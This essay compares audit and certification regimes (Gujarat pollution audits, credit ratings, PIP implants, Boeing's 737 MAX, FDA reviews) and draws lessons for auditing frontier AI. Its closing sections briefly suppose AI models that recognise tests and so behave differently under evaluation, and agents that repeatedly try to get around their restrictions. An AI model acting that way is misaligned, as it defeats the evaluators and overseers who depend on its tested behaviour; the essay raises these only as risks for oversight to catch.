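In practice, factories shopped around. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

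#### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. Roughly half of them, chosen at random, stayed under the old rules. The others had new rules for their 2009 and 2010 audits:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
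- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories under the old rules. The auditors there didn't know that anyone would repeat their readings. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the two sets of readings looked like this:

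| Factories under the old rules | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Auditors seem to have picked numbers just below the limit, which would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

#### Reports and emissions

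The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some cheating probably continued, because 39% of the auditors' soot and dust readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned to them than at their other factories. So better auditors joining the experiment can't fully explain the improvement.

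Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

The way the regulator punished factories probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up because the regulator already punished them severely when it had the evidence.

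Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, although they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. They can't tell how much each change contributed because they introduced most of the changes together, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The test also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have started colluding with the engineers.

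Gujarat changed its audit rules statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random and factories pay a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network that Duflo co-founded. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. J-PAL credits the experiment with a 28% cut in air and water pollution, but the original paper found little change in air pollution.

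### Which of these features do AI audit laws include?

| Feature | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July version | California AB 1405 and SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer picks the auditor | No | No | No |
| A central fund pays | No | No | No |
| The fee can't depend on the result | Yes | Yes | Yes, under SB 813 |
| An independent body routinely repeats some of the work | No | None apparent | None apparent |
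| A bad auditor can lose its status | No licence or register | Yes, for licensed verifiers | Yes |

These laws have more in common with Gujarat's old system than with the reform. Gujarat could already strike off bad auditors before 2009, but this did little good because nobody repeated their readings. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and requires the lead auditor to sign the report. But the attorney general gets only a redacted copy, which would make a careless audit harder to spot.

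The Gujarat rules would need some changes to work for frontier AI. An auditor in Gujarat took many readings, so if it invented ten of them, a 20% re-check would have about an 89% chance of covering at least one. An AI auditor might do only two audits a year. If the state re-checked one audit in five, it would have a 64% chance of checking neither. It would be better for the state to repeat part of every audit, which should be manageable with so few developers.

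Random assignment is also harder when few firms are qualified, and an auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive. A state could, for example, assign an AI auditor for three years and then replace it.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating agency assesses how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors paid for ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

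The two largest rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers at different times. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared their ratings of the same bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After it started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or were of lower quality.

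Before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and wanted the top rating, triple-A, for as much of each bundle as possible. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another agency. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied 916 collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by pools of other debts). They found that a leading agency had often rated a larger share of a deal triple-A than its own model supported, and that deals where it exceeded the model by more were later downgraded more severely. Duflo and colleagues cite another study that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company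 differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Fees don't explain the whole failure. Many investors, whom issuers weren't paying, also wrongly assumed that house prices wouldn't fall across the country at once. The rating agencies relied on loan data from the banks and generally didn't verify it, so even an honest analyst could have rated a bundle of bad loans too highly.

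In 2010 the Senate voted for a solution similar to Gujarat's, a board that would assign an agency to rate each new security of this kind. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it, so issuers still usually choose and pay their raters. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. State attorneys general can therefore help punish a bad checker, although this settlement came seven years after the crash.

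### PIP breast implants

In Europe, a manufacturer of high-risk medical devices chooses and pays a private organization, called a notified body, to check the devices before they go on sale. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, to certify its breast implants.

For most of the 2000s, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it always gave notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. TÜV Rheinland didn't test the implants or examine the business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying the wrong silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

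The American FDA inspected a PIP factory in 2000 and warned the company about serious failures in its quality controls. That inspection concerned saline implants, so it isn't a perfect comparison, but it suggests that a determined inspector could have found problems there years earlier.

PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and that it had no duty to test the implants. The European Court of Justice partly agreed in 2017, ruling that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must act if it has evidence that a device may not comply with the rules.

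European law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to makers of high-risk devices at least once every five years. AI auditors should also be able to visit unannounced, since a developer that knows the date of a visit can tighten its access controls or pause a risky experiment beforehand. The Illinois act gives auditors access to the materials they reasonably need, but has no provision for unannounced visits.

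### Boeing's delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to make every finding itself when it reviews a new aircraft design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to make some findings on its behalf. This is called delegated certification. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to the unit that did this work, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

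The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, but by November 2016 the unit was managing 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

#### How the flight-control software escaped full review

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. The first version could move a tail surface, which controls the aircraft's pitch, by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could activate repeatedly, and it relied on a single sensor.

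Boeing didn't send the FAA an updated safety assessment that reflected this change. The inspector general found that key FAA engineers were unfamiliar with the more powerful version. A panel of international aviation regulators concluded that Boeing had never evaluated the software as a complete system in the documents it submitted. Different people had looked at parts of it, using assumptions that were no longer true.

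Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed, although a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial.

Boeing's employees had to represent the FAA while working for a company in a hurry to compete with Airbus. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a congressional committee later published, 39% of respondents said they had experienced or perceived undue pressure.

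In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed and killed 189 people. The FAA estimated soon afterwards that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so.

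#### What Congress changed

Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and assign its own specialists to advise them. It can't delegate findings about certain critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and managers who interfere with employees doing delegated work can face penalties.

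A group of experts set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation against these employees less likely, but that it could still happen. The month before, a panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. The FAA had taken over the final certification of each new 737 MAX in 2019, but its inspectors couldn't see this manufacturing error in a finished aircraft, because the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts should have been.

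The FAA renewed Boeing's authority to make findings on its behalf for three years from June 2025. That September it let Boeing resume final certification of some individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors doing the work in alternate weeks. The FAA can therefore compare Boeing's findings with its own, much as the engineers in Gujarat made it possible to check the auditors.

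Delegation has worked much better than the MAX case alone suggests. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, until January 2025, without a major fatal crash, and delegation was common throughout. An AI licensing agency would probably have to delegate too, since most of the experts work for developers. The MAX case suggests that the agency's own staff should at least review new and changed safety features, and that the agency should be told if a developer makes a system more powerful after its review.

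### Drug-review deadlines

An approval agency with its own staff and the power to reject applications can still approve something too quickly. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has aimed to meet deadlines for its decisions. The usual targets are now ten months for a standard review and six for an urgent one.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that the FDA approved many drugs just before its review deadlines. The odds that a company later withdrew one of these drugs for safety reasons were about five times as high as for drugs approved at other times. But withdrawals are rare, so this estimate is very uncertain, and FDA staff disputed some of the data.

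Later research found a smaller difference. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Nearly a third later had a safety problem serious enough to prompt a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety announcement. Products approved close to a deadline had almost twice the rate of these problems.

A deadline might make reviewers rush, but reviewers might also take longest over drugs with doubtful evidence. The study also found fewer problems after reviews of under 200 days than after longer ones, so speed itself doesn't seem to be the cause, though the fastest reviews may have been the easiest.

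The deadlines also helped patients get useful drugs sooner. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. An AI agency with a 90-day deadline would face the same trade-off. It could reduce the pressure by refusing approval by default if the evidence was incomplete on day 90, but developers would object that a slow official could then block a release.

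### Does more testing before release pay off?

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compares American and European rules for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open blocked heart arteries. The FDA requires evidence that a stent is safe and effective. From 2004 to 2013, the period studied, European notified bodies certified only safety, so a manufacturer could start selling in Europe with much less testing.

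| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to a doctor, on average | 11 | 39 |
| Arrival of a stent sold in both markets | 10 months later | First |
| Stents with a published clinical trial | 85% of those the FDA approved | 20% of those sold only in Europe |
| Average number of patients in published trials | 1,313 | 280 for stents sold only in Europe |

Grennan and Town studied whether the extra American testing was worth the wait. They used monthly data on prices and purchases to track stents in European hospitals while some of the stents were going through American trials. European doctors could learn from those trials even though European law didn't require them. Comparing patients in the two markets directly would be misleading because hospitals and prices differ.

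Doctors' use of stents that were in American trials became less erratic over time and increased on average. Use of the other stents showed neither pattern. The stents in trials started out better on average, but doctors seemed about equally uncertain about both groups at first. Grennan and Town conclude that doctors learned something valuable from the trials.

They then modeled how doctors choose stents, how much doctors dislike uncertainty and how much they learn from a trial. Using this model, they estimated that Europe could have increased the total benefit to patients and manufacturers by 3–7% by requiring more testing. The best policy in the model required trials at least 16–17 months longer than Europe's, and was statistically indistinguishable from American policy. Europe also benefited from the stricter American rules, and would have lost about 6.4% of its benefit if the United States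 had adopted European ones.

This is good evidence that a demanding approval agency can be worth the delay. But both markets required safety testing, so the study can't show the value of a safety standard. It also doesn't show that public agencies check products better than private ones, because the FDA and the notified bodies asked for different evidence. Writing for LSE, Grennan and Town urge care in applying the results to other products.

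Monitoring after release could have helped even more. Doctors in Europe learned almost nothing from using stents, because nobody systematically recorded which patients did well with which stent. If monitoring had been free and as informative as a trial, the estimated gain would have been 15–18%. That is an extreme case, but it suggests a regulator should think about testing and monitoring together.

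### Choice, re-checks and data

| Case | Who chose the checker | Who paid | Main evidence | Was the work re-checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | The auditor's readings, some probably invented | No |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | A central fund | The auditor's readings | Yes, 20% of them |
| Credit ratings | The issuer | The issuer | The issuer's loan data | Rarely |
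| PIP implants | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Documents and announced visits | Not routinely |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, for delegated work | Boeing, for delegated work | Boeing's tests and analysis | Partly, by the FAA |
| American drugs | The law | Company fees and taxpayers | The company's trials | Yes, FDA staff reanalyse the data |

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often auditors or agencies fail. Only the Gujarat case has a randomly chosen comparison group, although the change at Standard & Poor's comes fairly close to having one.

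Whether a company can choose its reviewer may matter more than who pays for the review. Drug companies pay much of the cost of FDA reviews, but they can't take a rejected drug to a more lenient US agency. Bond issuers could go to another rating agency. AI developers can't replace New York's AI office, but in Illinois they can replace their auditor.

Independent checkers didn't help much when they saw only what the company chose to show them. The FAA's own engineers had no financial reason to approve a dangerous version of Boeing's software, but many of them didn't know that version existed. The EPA had a similar problem with Volkswagen.

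All product regulators rely on company data to some extent. FDA reviewers can rely on it more safely because they usually get results for individual patients, can comment on a trial's design before it starts and can inspect the trial sites. California gets only summaries of developers' internal risk assessments, and it is much easier to make a summary look good.

Even an accurate report needs to be backed by a credible penalty, as in Gujarat. If a developer would rather pay the penalty for a skipped test than delay a release, the public would learn more from better audits, but the model would be no safer.

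### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Frontier models change much faster than stents or aircraft. An extra 16 months of testing made sense for a device that doctors might use for years, but the leading AI model typically loses its lead within about two months. In Grennan and Town's model, the ideal trial gets shorter as testing becomes more expensive and longer as existing products improve. The first effect would favour quick reviews for AI, while the second would favour longer ones, because people lose less by waiting when they already have a good model.

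There are also far fewer past cases to learn from. Researchers could compare hundreds of drugs and count later safety problems, but only a few companies build frontier models, and none has yet caused a disaster on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. An auditor might approve every model for ten years without anyone knowing whether it was skilled or lucky. Shavell's conditions favour setting rules in advance for harms too large for a company to pay for, but it is hardest to measure how well auditors and agencies prevent those harms.

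Gujarat's engineers could repeat an auditor's reading because everyone agreed on how to measure soot. Re-checking whether an AI developer ran a promised test would be similarly straightforward. But two competent evaluators could honestly disagree about whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. If a regulator cut evaluators' pay for disagreeing with the re-check, it might only teach them to give the conventional answer.

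AI is easier to re-check than pollution in one way, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and its test environment, while a factory's emissions can change between visits. A public body could then repeat a test months later with the same settings. It would need secure computers and access to the developer's tools, and it would have to vary some tests in case the model had learned to recognise them.

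Developers can also monitor models after release better than hospitals monitored stents, because they have usage logs for the models they run themselves. This could catch problems that testing missed, such as agents repeatedly trying to get around their restrictions. But nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are public, whereas the FAA could ground the 737 MAX after two crashes.
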